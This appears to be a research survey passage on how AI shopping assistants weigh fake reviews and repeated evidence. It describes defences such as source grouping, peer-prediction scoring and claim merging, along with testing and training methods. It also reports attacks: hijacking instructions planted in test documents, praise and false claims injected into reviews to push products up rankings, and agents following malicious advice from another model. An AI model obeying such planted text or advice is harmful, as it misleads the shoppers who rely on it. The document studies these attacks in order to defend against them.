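Some newer models are much harder to fool with fake companies or deals. ConsumerAffairs reports that the marketing agency Fractl placed an invented company among five real ones in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in at least 94% of runs. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently left it out and explained that it could not verify the company. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a separate test of nine models over 6,156 shopping runs,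 in which only Claude Opus never bought an obviously fake deal.

Public assistants still make similar mistakes. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked assistants about 151 brands. Risky shopping sites, such as those impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it.

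Checking that a company exists is a good defence against Apollo-9 or a fake shop, but it won't catch forty bought reviews of a real purifier, because the company, product and shop are all genuine.

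## Weighing sources before the model writes

Warning a model about repetition helps only a little. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave models two texts on one side of a yes-or-no question and one text on the other, then repeated the single text until there were four copies. Across six open-weight models, the copies made the model choose that text's side 9 to 52 percentage points more often. Marking the copies as one source and telling the model to count each source once removed at most 28% of the effect.

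The alternative is to process the evidence before the model receives it. Researchers have published at least three ways to do this: grouping records that share an origin, scoring sources by how they agree with one another, and merging equivalent claims.

### Grouping reviews by origin

Liu and colleagues' method needs the retrieved records and a list showing which of them share an origin. A shop might compile that list from refunds, devices and shared reviewers. The method then has three steps:

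1. It puts all records with the same origin into one group.
2. Within each group, it deletes exact copies and joins the remaining passages, so a detail that appears in only one record survives.
3. It passes the model one record per group, and each group's contribution has a fixed upper limit.

If a group's contribution, a, can be no larger than B, the total evidence is

E = sum of a(distinct contents of the group) over all groups

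Adding another copy of a review to its group does not change E. Together, 45 bought reviews contribute at most B if the shop recognises them as one group, but up to 45B if it treats them as separate. The agreement filter in FORGE had a similar weakness, because it counted pages.

It matters which posts are in each group, as well as how many groups there are, because different groupings can give very different evidence. Suppose four short posts read "ran it for a year", "filter still fine", "ran it for a day" and "filter clogged", and two people wrote two posts each. If one person wrote the first two, that buyer's filter was still fine after a year and the other's clogged within a day. If one person wrote the first and last, that buyer's filter clogged after a year and the other's was still fine after a day.

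### What a wrong grouping costs

To measure the effect of mistakes, Liu and colleagues showed four models the same four 40-word passages from a single document, in the same order, either as one record or as four. Wrongly splitting the document into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 points. Wrongly merging four passages from different sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points.

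Four records also bring more labels and formatting than one. When the researchers gave both versions the same number of slots and length, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points, so much of the original difference probably came from how the records were presented. That is still a practical problem, because most retrieval systems present each page or review as a separate item.

In another test, closer to fake reviews, the researchers invented 48 pairs of products and wrote a campaign of four texts in different genres that all restated the same three facts. For comparison, they wrote four texts based on separate laboratory, user-panel, endurance and service data. The table shows how the probability of the favoured product changed, with the number of slots held constant.

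| Model | Campaign shown as four records instead of one | Independent sources merged from four records into one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +9.7 points | −5.4 points |
| Phi-4-mini | +27.4 points | −15.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | −4.4 points | −3.0 points |

A campaign with varied wording had more influence on three of the four models when its texts were presented separately. But the results depended heavily on the order of the records. For Qwen3-8B, showing the independent sources as four records instead of one raised the probability by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the other. Grouping controls what the model receives, but it can't guarantee that the model will respond sensibly. The four models are also small and much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

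Grouping the reviews correctly is harder. If ten strangers and ten of a broker's recruits happened to write the same ten reviews, a program that reads only the text would group both sets the same way and be wrong about at least one. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a program can always find the right grouping from text alone only if identical texts never have different origins.

They also tried three ways of guessing the groups in their invented campaigns. Searching for exact copies or shared three-word phrases found none of the 96 campaigns. A program that compared the meaning of the texts found all 96 and kept all the independent sources apart. However, the independent sources in this test reported different facts. Real buyers of a quiet purifier all report that it is quiet, so a program that groups by meaning could easily merge them.

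### Estimating the number of independent sources

Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Irwan Rahadi that traces where records came from, calculates an "effective independent evidence count" and gives clusters of copies less weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* explains why simply counting messages is misleading when AI agents pass them to one another. Three agents that use the same search results or the same tool may provide much less independent information than three separate sources would.

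Reducing reviews to a single number of independent sources is risky when nobody knows whether the reviews are connected. In the earlier example, ten favourable reviews had a 0.3 chance of being one campaign, so the expected number of independent sources is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10, or 7.3. If each source doubles the odds that the purifier is good, 7.3 sources multiply them by about 158, whereas the correct figure was 1.25.

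The average is wrong because it leaves out what the unbroken praise suggests about a campaign and counts a paid campaign as one honest buyer. A safer method is to calculate the probability of the reviews under each possible grouping and then combine those probabilities, as in the earlier calculation.

### Scoring sources by how they agree

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, describe a method from Google Research that doesn't need a list of origins. Truthful Text Summarization uses peer prediction, which scores sources by how informatively they agree with one another when the truth is unknown. It has five steps:

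1. It splits the sources at random into two halves.
2. A language model summarises each half and breaks the summary into single factual claims. The method judges each source only on claims from the other half, so no source can influence the claims used to judge it.
3. The model labels each source's stance on each claim as support, contradiction or no stance.
4. The method scores every source against the others.
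5. It discards sources that score below a threshold, and the model writes the final summary from the rest.

For two sources and one claim, the score is

agreement on the same claim − agreement across two different claims

Agreement is 1 if both sources take a stance and the stances match, and 0 otherwise. The second term compares the sources' stances on different claims, such as one source's stance on noise and the other's on the filter. Two sources that support everything match as often on different claims as on the same claim, so the subtraction cancels their agreement. The method averages the result over all the claims and all the other sources.

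If the sources err independently, the expected score for a pair is

2π(1 − π) × α₁α₂ × η₁η₂

where π is the share of claims that are true, α is the chance that a source takes a stance on a claim, and η is how much more often it supports true claims than false ones. A source whose statements have nothing to do with the truth has an η of 0 and an expected score of zero.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 1,299 from ClashEval, a benchmark of conflicting evidence. Each question came with seven documents. Four were full paraphrases of a correct reference text, and one was correct but brief. The other two argued for a wrong answer, and one of them also contained instructions meant to hijack the model.

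| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Model told to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Summary rebuilt from majority claims | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

These are large gains, but five of the seven documents were correct, so the ordinary summaries should have done far better than 25%. The hijacking instructions probably misled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the small model that wrote the summaries. Some of the improvement therefore comes from removing those instructions, which an ordinary fake review doesn't contain.

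The method gives low scores to sources that take a stance on few claims, even when they are right. The brief but correct document averaged 0.039 on one benchmark and 0.053 on the other, both below the threshold of 0.06. Many honest reviews mention only one or two features, so the method could score them low too.

In another test, four of the eight sources contradicted every claim. They scored almost zero, compared with about 0.03 for the truthful sources, and 74.2% of the final answers were correct. A rule that rewarded agreement with the majority gave those four sources the highest scores, and only 9.5% of the answers were correct. But Jiang and colleagues had lowered the threshold from 0.06 to 0.01 for this test. The average truthful source would also have fallen below the original threshold, and the people running a real system wouldn't know in advance how many of its sources were useless.

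The method also raised accuracy from 46.3% to 65.9% on 43 questions with mostly real web pages. The scores separated honest from deceptive sources less well there. Deceptive pages averaged 0.047, and the lowest-scoring group of truthful pages averaged 0.049.

### Fakes that agree claim by claim

An example shows the strength of the score and how to defeat it. Suppose a purifier is quiet and removes smells, but its filter clogs quickly and it is hard to clean. The method tests reviewers on four claims.

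| Reviewer | Quiet | Filter lasts | Removes smells | Easy to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest buyer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Uniform praise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scripted fake | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Two uniform praisers agree on every claim, but they also agree across every pair of different claims, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. A uniform praiser and an honest buyer agree half the time on the same claim and half the time across different claims, so they also score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Two honest buyers agree on all four claims but on only a third of the pairs of different claims, so they score 1 − 0.33 = 0.67.

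The scripted fakes follow a seller's instructions to admit one real fault and lie about the filter. Two of them score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a scripted fake paired with an honest buyer scores 0.33. In a pool of eight scripted fakes and two honest buyers, each fake averages 0.46 and each honest buyer 0.37. A threshold of 0.4 would keep all the fakes and discard both buyers. (Scores run high here because there are only four claims.)

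The fake reviews succeed because they share a script, which violates the formula's assumption that sources are independent. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicate sources cause this problem and suggest removing them first, but that might miss reviews that follow the same script in different words. The four truthful documents in the main experiment were also paraphrases of one text, so their agreement would probably have earned them high scores even if that text had been false.

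Uniform praise scores zero only when all the claims are favourable. If the draft also contains the claims "the fan rattles" and "the filter clogs", a reviewer who calls the purifier perfect supports the compliments and contradicts the complaints. With two claims of each kind, two such reviewers would score 0.67, the same as the honest pair. A review that says only "Love it!" neither supports nor contradicts any claim, so it still scores zero.

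But if a purifier really is good in all four respects, honest buyers will all say so, and their reviews will score zero, just like uniform praise. In the formula, 2π(1 − π) is 0.5 when half the claims are true but only 0.095 when 95% of them are.

The method doesn't penalize a reviewer for mentioning something that nobody else does, as long as nobody contradicts it. But if ten sources say one thing and one says the opposite, agreement among sources gives no reason to believe the one. For such cases, Jiang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation, which doesn't help an unknown buyer with a true complaint.

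Cost is another obstacle. Seven documents cost about seven cents per question. At the same rate per source, the 2,075 reviews of the average Amazon product in the earlier sample would cost about $21. Reviews are shorter than web pages, and a shop could reuse the scores, so the real cost might be much lower.

### Merging equivalent claims

*ANTIDOTE*, a paper from Fudan University, starts from the observation that most reviews contain little information about the product. The researchers collected reviews from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao and sampled 2,500 in each of four categories. A language model then marked every passage that described or judged a concrete feature of the product or its delivery and service. These passages made up about 20% of the text. The rest included general praise and emotion.

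The researchers then tested whether more of this general praise could move a product up a ranking. In each of 20 categories, a model ranked about 50 products based on their reviews. The researchers added a sentence to some of the last-place product's reviews, calling it, for example, "the best purchase I have ever made". The more reviews they altered, the higher the product rose with both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, although the added sentences contained no facts about it.

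Their defence, a module called Sieve, works as follows:

1. A language model extracts each claim that ties a concrete feature to an observation, and marks it as positive or negative. It discards general praise, claims of popularity and promises to buy again.
2. The model gives equivalent claims the same label. For example, "whisper quiet" and "I can't hear it at night" both become a positive claim about noise.
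3. Sieve records whether each labelled claim occurs, but not how often. It keeps positive and negative claims separate, so a disputed feature has one of each.
4. The ranking model receives this profile and the product's specifications instead of the reviews.

When the researchers added general praise to every review of the last-placed product, Sieve limited the product's rise to two places. When they removed the step that merges claims but kept the step that extracts them, the product rose 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 17 with Qwen3.5. The extraction step should have discarded the praise, but some of it evidently got through as claims. Praise written by someone who knew how Sieve works raised the product five to seven places.

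The researchers also added false but specific claims, which are closer to what a careful seller would buy. The table shows how many places the last-ranked product rose.

| Reviews with false claims | GPT-5.5, no defence | GPT-5.5, Sieve | Qwen3.5, no defence | Qwen3.5, Sieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| 60% | 28 | 13 | 33 | 14 |
| 100% | 40 | 14 | 44 | 16 |

Sieve greatly reduces the benefit of repeating a false claim, but not the benefit of making it in the first place. With GPT-5.5, the product had already gained 10 of its 14 places when a fifth of the reviews contained false claims. This is because Sieve gives "The filter lasts two years" the same label whether it is true or false, and does not compare it with a test or the manufacturer's data. The paper states that Sieve does not verify individual claims.

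Sieve didn't seem to harm recommendations when there was no attack. On Taobao, with GPT-5.5, the share of recommended products that suited a simulated shopper rose from 56.0% to 57.1%, as judged by another language model. Sieve increased the amount of text the models processed by about 70%, but added only three seconds to a 20-second task. A shop could prepare the profiles in advance.

### One campaign, three designs

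No published test has run all three designs on the same reviews, but the purifier example shows how they would differ. As before, 60 reviews call it quiet and 15 call it loud, and the seller commissioned 45 of the 60. Suppose each hired reviewer follows the script above but writes a detailed account in their own words, admitting that the purifier is hard to clean but claiming that the filter lasts. All 30 genuine buyers say that the filter clogs and that the purifier removes smells and is hard to clean.

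On the same four claims, the fakes and the genuine buyers who call the purifier quiet both average 0.40 under peer prediction. Genuine buyers who call it loud average 0.26, so a threshold of 0.3 would remove every report of noise.

| Evidence passed to the model | Quiet : loud | Filter lasts : filter clogs |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine buyers only | 15 : 15 | 0 : 30 |
| All reviews, unprocessed | 60 : 15 | 45 : 30 |
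| Grouping, with the right groups | 16 : 15 | 1 : 30 |
| Peer prediction, threshold of 0.3 | 60 : 0 | 45 : 15 |
| Claim merging | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

Grouping comes closest to the genuine reviews, but only because it assumes we already know which reviews belong to the campaign, which is the hardest thing to work out. A shop may be able to tell from its account records. An outside assistant that has to group reviews by meaning may wrongly include the 15 genuine buyers who call the purifier quiet in the campaign.

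Peer prediction does worst here and makes the evidence more one-sided than leaving the reviews alone. Claim merging limits the campaign's influence without any account data. It happens to give the right balance on noise, where genuine buyers are evenly split, but it also presents opinion on the filter as evenly split, when genuine buyers all complain about it.

A shop could combine the methods by first grouping reviews from connected accounts, then counting how many groups make each claim. The model would then receive a count of one group saying the filter lasts and 30 saying it clogs. The campaign would still count once when it should not count at all, but one group has little effect against 30.

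### What compression does to honest agreement

The filter loses information because it records only whether a claim occurs, not how often. A purifier whose fan rattles for one buyer in 500 has an occasional fault, and one whose fan rattles for half its buyers has a bad design, but Sieve produces the same profile for both. Reducing ten independent favourable reviews to one also discards nearly all of their evidence, cutting the likelihood ratio in the earlier calculation from 1,024 to 2.

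Sieve also makes some attacks cheaper because it lets one detailed fake review establish a claim. A seller can buy one review per feature instead of dozens, and a rival can do the same with complaints. At the prices worked out earlier, a competitor would pay about $27 on Amazon for one false report that a $25 purifier rattles, and in the profile that report would count as much as hundreds of genuine reports that the fan is silent.

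Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, use a measure that keeps the balance of opinion. They designed it to check finished answers for overconfidence, but the same calculation would work on reviews. A language model labels each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, and the measure is

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

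An even split gives 0.5, and nine supporters to one opponent give 0.1. For the claim that the purifier is quiet, the 75 reviews give 15/75, or 0.2, because each fake review counts in full. Counting groups instead of reviews gives 15/31, or 0.48, which is close to the 0.5 among genuine buyers.

The labels can be a problem for any of these methods. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash, *ConflictScore* was right in 93% of 2,293 test cases about whether the evidence on a claim conflicted. The researchers examined 50 of the mistaken labels and found that in 11 cases the document itself both supported and contradicted the claim. Honest reviews are often mixed in the same way. A review that says the purifier is silent on low and deafening on high is more useful than one that says only "quiet" or "loud", but a method that needs a yes or a no will record only half of it.

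## Testing and training a model to weigh reviews

Testers who give a model forty real reviews of a purifier usually don't know which ones the seller bought, so they can't say what the model should conclude. If they invent the purifier, its buyers and its seller instead, they can calculate the right answer for every page of reviews.

### A test with a known answer

The design that follows is a proposal. No published benchmark seems to do this for reviews, though some do it for simpler kinds of evidence. A program would build each page in five steps:

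1. It makes the purifier good or bad with equal probability and hides the result.
2. It draws honest buyers' verdicts at the rates used earlier, 80% praise for a good purifier and 40% for a bad one.
3. It decides whether the seller runs a campaign, again at the earlier rates of 0.2 for a good purifier and 0.5 for a bad one. On some pages it also adds individual plants or a rival's fake complaints.
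4. It gives each review a date, an account history and a purchase label, at known rates for honest and planted reviews.
5. A single writer, human or machine, turns every verdict into text, so that style doesn't give the planted reviews away.

The program knows all these rates, so it can work out how likely the purifier is to be good given everything on the page. For example, suppose a campaign always adds six favourable reviews in one week, and that six of ten honest reviews fall in the same week on 10% of pages without a campaign. A model then sees six favourable reviews from one week and four from other times of the year, two of which are complaints. The likelihood ratio is

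(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8⁶) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4⁶) × 2²/3² ≈ 0.20

which gives a 16% chance that the purifier is good. A reader who treated all ten reviews as independent would say 97%.

An estimate based only on the four reviews from outside the busy week is 31%. That is still too high, because bad sellers run more campaigns, so the burst itself is evidence against the purifier. If the same ten reviews had arrived evenly over a year, they could not have come from a campaign, and the correct estimate would be 98%. Testers can check whether a model uses the dates at all by showing it both versions of the page, which differ only in their dates.

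The closest published equivalent is *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. Each of its problems has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that issue three reports each. Each report is right 65% of the time, and the researchers vary how strongly errors within a source are correlated. If the errors are independent, three agreeing reports from one source count as three. At a correlation of 0.3 they count as about 1.7 independent reports, at 0.6 as about 1.3, and at 1 as one.

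The researchers gave four models 2,976 problems, with and without an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction on all 744 problems, which raised their mean squared error by 0.044, equivalent to being about 21 percentage points off. Following the instruction perfectly produces an error of that size by itself, so both models must have been almost exactly right without it. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction on only 165 of the problems, yet its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were independent and better when the reports were copies.

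These results suggest that leading models can do the arithmetic when given the numbers. The prompts stated how reliable the reports were and how closely they were related, which no shopping site does. Even the most closely related reports also depended on the truth, whereas reviews from a paid campaign don't. Reasoning also helps. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models with reasoning switched off updated probabilities inaccurately in both of its environments, while recent reasoning models came close to the exact answer in one.

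A second version of the review test should therefore withhold the rates and let the model learn them from past pages labeled with their outcomes. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a synthetic benchmark that works this way. Each problem lists earlier cases with up to five yes-or-no features and their outcomes, then asks for the probability in a new case. For reviews, the features could be a burst of praise, a set of new accounts or an overlap in reviewers. Neither version needs to cost much, since the full run of *Double counting* cost $99.45.

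### What to measure

A proper scoring rule, unlike the payments in Gandhi and colleagues' survey, gives a model its best expected score when it states the probability that the evidence supports. One such rule is the Brier score. To calculate it, testers count a good purifier as 1 and a bad one as 0, then square the difference between that outcome and the stated probability, so lower scores are better. If the correct probability is b and the model states q, the expected score is

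b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

On the page with the burst, b is 0.16. An answer of 97% has an expected score of 0.13 + 0.66, or 0.79. An answer of 50% has an expected score of 0.25, and an answer of 16% has one of 0.13. The first term, 0.13, is due to luck, and no reader can avoid it. Testers know b for invented pages, so they can leave that term out and score only the error.

A calibration curve shows whether the model's probabilities are too high or too low. Testers collect all the pages where the model gave a probability of about 80% that the purifier was good, count how many of those purifiers were good, and do the same for other probabilities. If only half of the "80%" purifiers were good, the model gives praise too much weight. Testers also need the Brier score, because a model that gave 50% for every page would be perfectly calibrated in this test without distinguishing good purifiers from bad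 ones.

Testers should also add copies of a review. The answer should stay the same if a retrieval system delivered one review twice by accident, but it should change if a seller posted the copies. Where only campaigns produce word-for-word duplicates, a duplicate should usually make the purifier look worse. The test therefore has to give the model some way to tell where a copy came from.

A model that ignored everything it read would pass the check for accidental copies. Testers can catch such a model by adding reviews from new, separate buyers. On a page certain to contain no planted reviews, each extra favourable review should double the model's odds, raising its estimate from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. A model whose estimate rises in smaller steps is discarding some of the information in honest reviews.

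Testers can measure the harm done by disbelief by counting the good purifiers on honest pages that the model fails to recommend. Whether the model should recommend a purifier depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the shopper. If buying a bad purifier is three times as bad as missing a good one, the model should recommend a purifier only when its chance of being good is above 75%. Suppose the correct figure is 80% and the model doesn't recommend the purifier. It may have put the chance at 70%, or it may have put it at 80% and failed to act on it.

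Sun and colleagues measure these two kinds of loss separately. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made neither kind of error on problems with at most one feature. With five features, the loss came mainly from wrong probabilities. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 often failed at the second step. Even when given the probability, it chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time.

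### Truth about real products

A model could do well on invented pages but badly on real Amazon pages, so testers also need some real cases. Three kinds of evidence can partly establish the correct answer in those cases.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers seen recruiting reviewers | The seller tried to buy reviews | Misses sellers who recruit privately, and doesn't identify the bought reviews |
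| Reviews that a platform later deleted | The platform rejected them | Treats the platform's mistakes as truth |
| Laboratory tests | How well the product performs | Says nothing about whether the reviews are honest |

Almost none of the products that He and colleagues found in Facebook groups came from well-known brands, so a model could score well on them by distrusting every brand it hadn't heard of. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing each product with a similar one from another unknown brand.

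Using a platform's deletions to label fake reviews rewards a model for imitating the platform. The reviews Amazon deleted had more photos on average than the rest, so a model trained on its decisions might learn to distrust photos. Fakes that the platform missed would be labelled honest, and a model that caught one would be marked wrong. Recent reviews are especially unreliable examples of honesty because the platform has had less time to delete the fakes. *Under the Influence* uses similar evidence for its shopping task, in which the scams are real listings that Facebook Marketplace or Kijiji later removed. Scams that the moderators missed could not be labelled as scams in the test.

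Laboratory tests, such as the Which? tests that Akesson and colleagues used, don't depend on reviews. A laboratory can measure a purifier's noise in an afternoon, but not whether its filter will last two years in a house with a dog. Laboratories also test few products. The seller of a good purifier may still have bought reviews, so a good test result doesn't show that the reviews are genuine. Testers should choose products that the laboratory assessed after the model's training ended, and block the model from searching for the results.

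These sources have different errors, so agreement between them is useful. If a seller recruited reviewers and its purifier then failed a laboratory test, a model that recommends the purifier because of its reviews has probably been misled. Testers could also give a model two saved copies of a page, one from before a large deletion of reviews and one from after. A model that weighs reviews well should give much the same assessment for both copies, and testers can check this without labeling individual reviews.

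No one can calculate the correct probability for a real purifier, but testers can still compare two instructions by giving the model the same products under each. The part of the Brier score that is due to luck then cancels when the testers subtract one score from the other. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* recommends this comparison for deciding whether to tell a model to count each source once. The comparison requires many products, because a model can reason well about a single purifier and still be unlucky.

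### Training a model to ignore repetition

Repetition bias is the easiest fault to train away, because trainers don't need to know which answer is true. Schuster and colleagues use two versions of Gemma-3-4B. One, the teacher, never changes. The other, the student, starts out identical but has a small set of extra weights that training can adjust.

The training examples come in pairs. In the first prompt, two sources give conflicting tables, as in the experiments described earlier. The second prompt is the same except that one table, chosen at random, appears twice. The teacher answers only the first prompt, and the student learns to give the teacher's answer to both. Training minimises

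λ × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + (1 − λ) × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match. The first part keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice. Schuster and colleagues set λ to 0.2, so the second part has four times the weight. (Their appendix gives 200, which is presumably a misprint, since the second weight would then be negative.)

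Suppose the teacher gives a newspaper's answer a probability of 70%. The student gives the same probability when nothing is repeated, so the first part of the loss is zero, but it drops to 40% when the rival table appears twice. The divergence in the second part is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18, which adds 0.15 to the loss after weighting. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss.

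The researchers trained the student on 1,500 examples about 12 fictional entities, using only newspapers and named people as sources. They then trained it for another 200 steps on the first part of the loss alone, to restore more of the original preferences. They tested it on 361 other entities and two source types absent from training, government agencies and social media users. They also added a prompt telling the student to assess the credibility of its sources. The results are averages over seven training runs.

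| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 points | 9.6 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

Repetition bias fell by up to 79.2%, while at least 72.5% of the original source preference remained. The new source types were absent from training, so the student model must have learned something more general than a rule about newspapers. Each run took less than an hour on one graphics card.

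The method makes the student consistent with the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong. If the teacher gives more weight to a registry's opinion of a purifier's noise than to a buyer's, the student will too. Training also used only exact copies, and the loss did not reward the student for responding to a second, independent source, so a student that did not respond to real agreement among buyers could still score well. To use the method on reviews, trainers could add examples in which the extra review comes from a separate buyer, with the probability from the generated test as the target.

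### Training on a Bayesian reader's guesses

Calculated probabilities have worked as targets in a related task. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users whose preferences the models had to work out. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right 81% of the time after the last round.

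The researchers trained three small models in two ways. One used examples of the flights the users wanted, and the other used examples of the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

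Models learned more from training on the Bayesian program's guesses than from training on the correct answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. If a user chooses a cheap, short flight in the first round, they may care about price, duration or both. The correct answer in the next round depends on facts the model hasn't seen, so training on it encourages the model to settle on one explanation too early. The program bases its guesses only on what the user has shown so far.

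The benefit carried over to shopping for real products described in text, a task for which nobody had written a Bayesian program. Models trained on guesses about flights chose the right product 69% to 73% of the time, compared with 61% to 66% for models trained on correct answers and 43% to 59% for the original models.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what the training had changed inside the models. The version of Gemma trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The researchers used probes to estimate what each model represented about the user's preferences, then put those estimates into the exact formula. This raised agreement by two percentage points for the guess-trained version and by nine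 for the answer-trained version, so the answer-trained version held useful information that it didn't fully use. When the researchers altered these internal representations directly, the guess-trained version usually changed its recommendations to match, while the answer-trained version did so at a rate close to chance.

Both studies rewarded models for imitating a reader who infers what someone likes. Judging reviews also requires inferring whether the reviewer is honest, but the simulated users never tried to deceive anyone. Replacing one of a user's five choices with a random one made little difference to the trained models, while replacing three lowered their agreement with the program. Random choices resemble careless reviews more than bought ones, because bought reviews are all biased in the same direction.

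The generated review pages could supply the missing kind of example. On the page with a burst, the training target would be 16%, even if that particular purifier happened to be good. Sun and colleagues have tested a suitable reward in other domains:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − correct probability)²

A model that gave a probability of 97% for that page would receive a reward of 0.34, and one that gave 31% would receive 0.98. This training improved the models' probabilities but not necessarily their decisions. Rewarding only decisions improved the decisions but not necessarily the probabilities, probably because the models found shortcuts that didn't require accurate probabilities. Rewarding both improved both, as long as the test questions had the same format as the training questions. A summariser trained to state a percentage might therefore still write a paragraph that is too favourable.

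### Acting on a suspicion

A model can recognise that information is bad and still use it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* tested models on logic problems that came with a proposed answer. In some trials, models were asked to check the answer, and in others, to solve the problem with the answer in view. When solving the problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when checking. Rewarding a summariser only for flagging fake reviews may therefore not improve its summaries.

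*Under the Influence* found a similar gap. Models could usually tell bad advice from good but often followed the bad advice anyway. In the shopping task, an agent had to choose the best of four listings for the same item, one of them a scam, while a second model gave it advice. The researchers tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on ten of these choices and on tasks about navigating websites and merging code. Malicious advice cut the agents' success rate in shopping by 46 percentage points on average. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, malicious advice averaged −0.47 across the three tasks and helpful advice averaged 0.54.

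The researchers' remedy, called a vigilance harness, is a procedure around the model that involves no training. One query extracts the action the advisor recommends. A second rates that action without seeing the advisor's argument, and a third asks the model what it would do with no advice. The harness starts with a trust level of 0.5 in the advisor and updates it with Bayes' rule, softened so that one rating can't change that trust too much. It follows the advice only if trust in the advisor exceeds the model's estimated accuracy when working alone.

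With the paper's settings, a first piece of advice with a positive rating v raises trust to

0.5 + 0.25v²

The models succeeded about 70% of the time on their own. At that success rate, the advice can override the model's choice only if v is above 0.89, so the harness ignores most first suggestions, good or bad.

Its results fit this. Under malicious advice, the harness raised success by 36 percentage points on average and by 45 in shopping. A simple prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative raised it by 18 points on average and by 25 in shopping. Under helpful advice, the harness lowered success by 17 points and the prompt lowered it by 16. Helpful advice had raised success by only about 20 points, so both remedies removed most of its benefit.

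Separating a claim from the text that argues for it could also help with reviews, since enthusiasm would have less influence. However, the second query works in shopping because a model can check a listing's price and description for signs of a scam, whereas nothing on an air purifier's page lets it check a reviewer's claim that the fan is quiet.

### Training a summariser to please the shopper

Published training for review summaries has had other aims. Feng and Jiang (2025), in *SUMFORU*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write a summary for a particular kind of shopper and rate the product's suitability out of ten. They used Amazon reviews and had a language model describe each shopper from that person's past reviews. The training had two stages:

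1. The small model learned to imitate summaries by a much larger one, Qwen3-235B.
2. The small model wrote several summaries of the same reviews. Qwen3-235B compared them and gave higher rewards to those that better matched the shopper's priorities, and reinforcement learning made such summaries more likely.

Three people ranked the summaries for ten products and put the fully trained model's first 80% of the time. One wig had both glowing and angry reviews. The original model rated it 9 out of 10 and mentioned no faults, while the trained model rated it 4 and reported visible tracks and poor quality. Training can therefore make a summariser give more weight to complaints.

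The reward did not depend on whether the reviews were genuine, and it may also have made the summaries less faithful to them. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the second stage raised the score for matching the shopper from 0.55 to 0.89 but lowered the score for faithfulness to the reviews from 0.53 to 0.43. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, faithfulness improved. Qwen3-235B also supplied the rewards, so its high score for matching the shopper is weaker evidence than the human rankings.

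Some of Feng and Jiang's other design choices affect fake reviews indirectly. They removed favourable reviews that no one had marked as helpful, which would exclude some low-effort fakes. They also instructed the model to "ignore isolated or contradictory negatives that appear only once." This would filter out a fake complaint that a rival posted only once, but it would also filter out a real one. If forty paid reviews praise a purifier and a single buyer reports that it overheats, the model should leave out the overheating.

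### How training can go wrong

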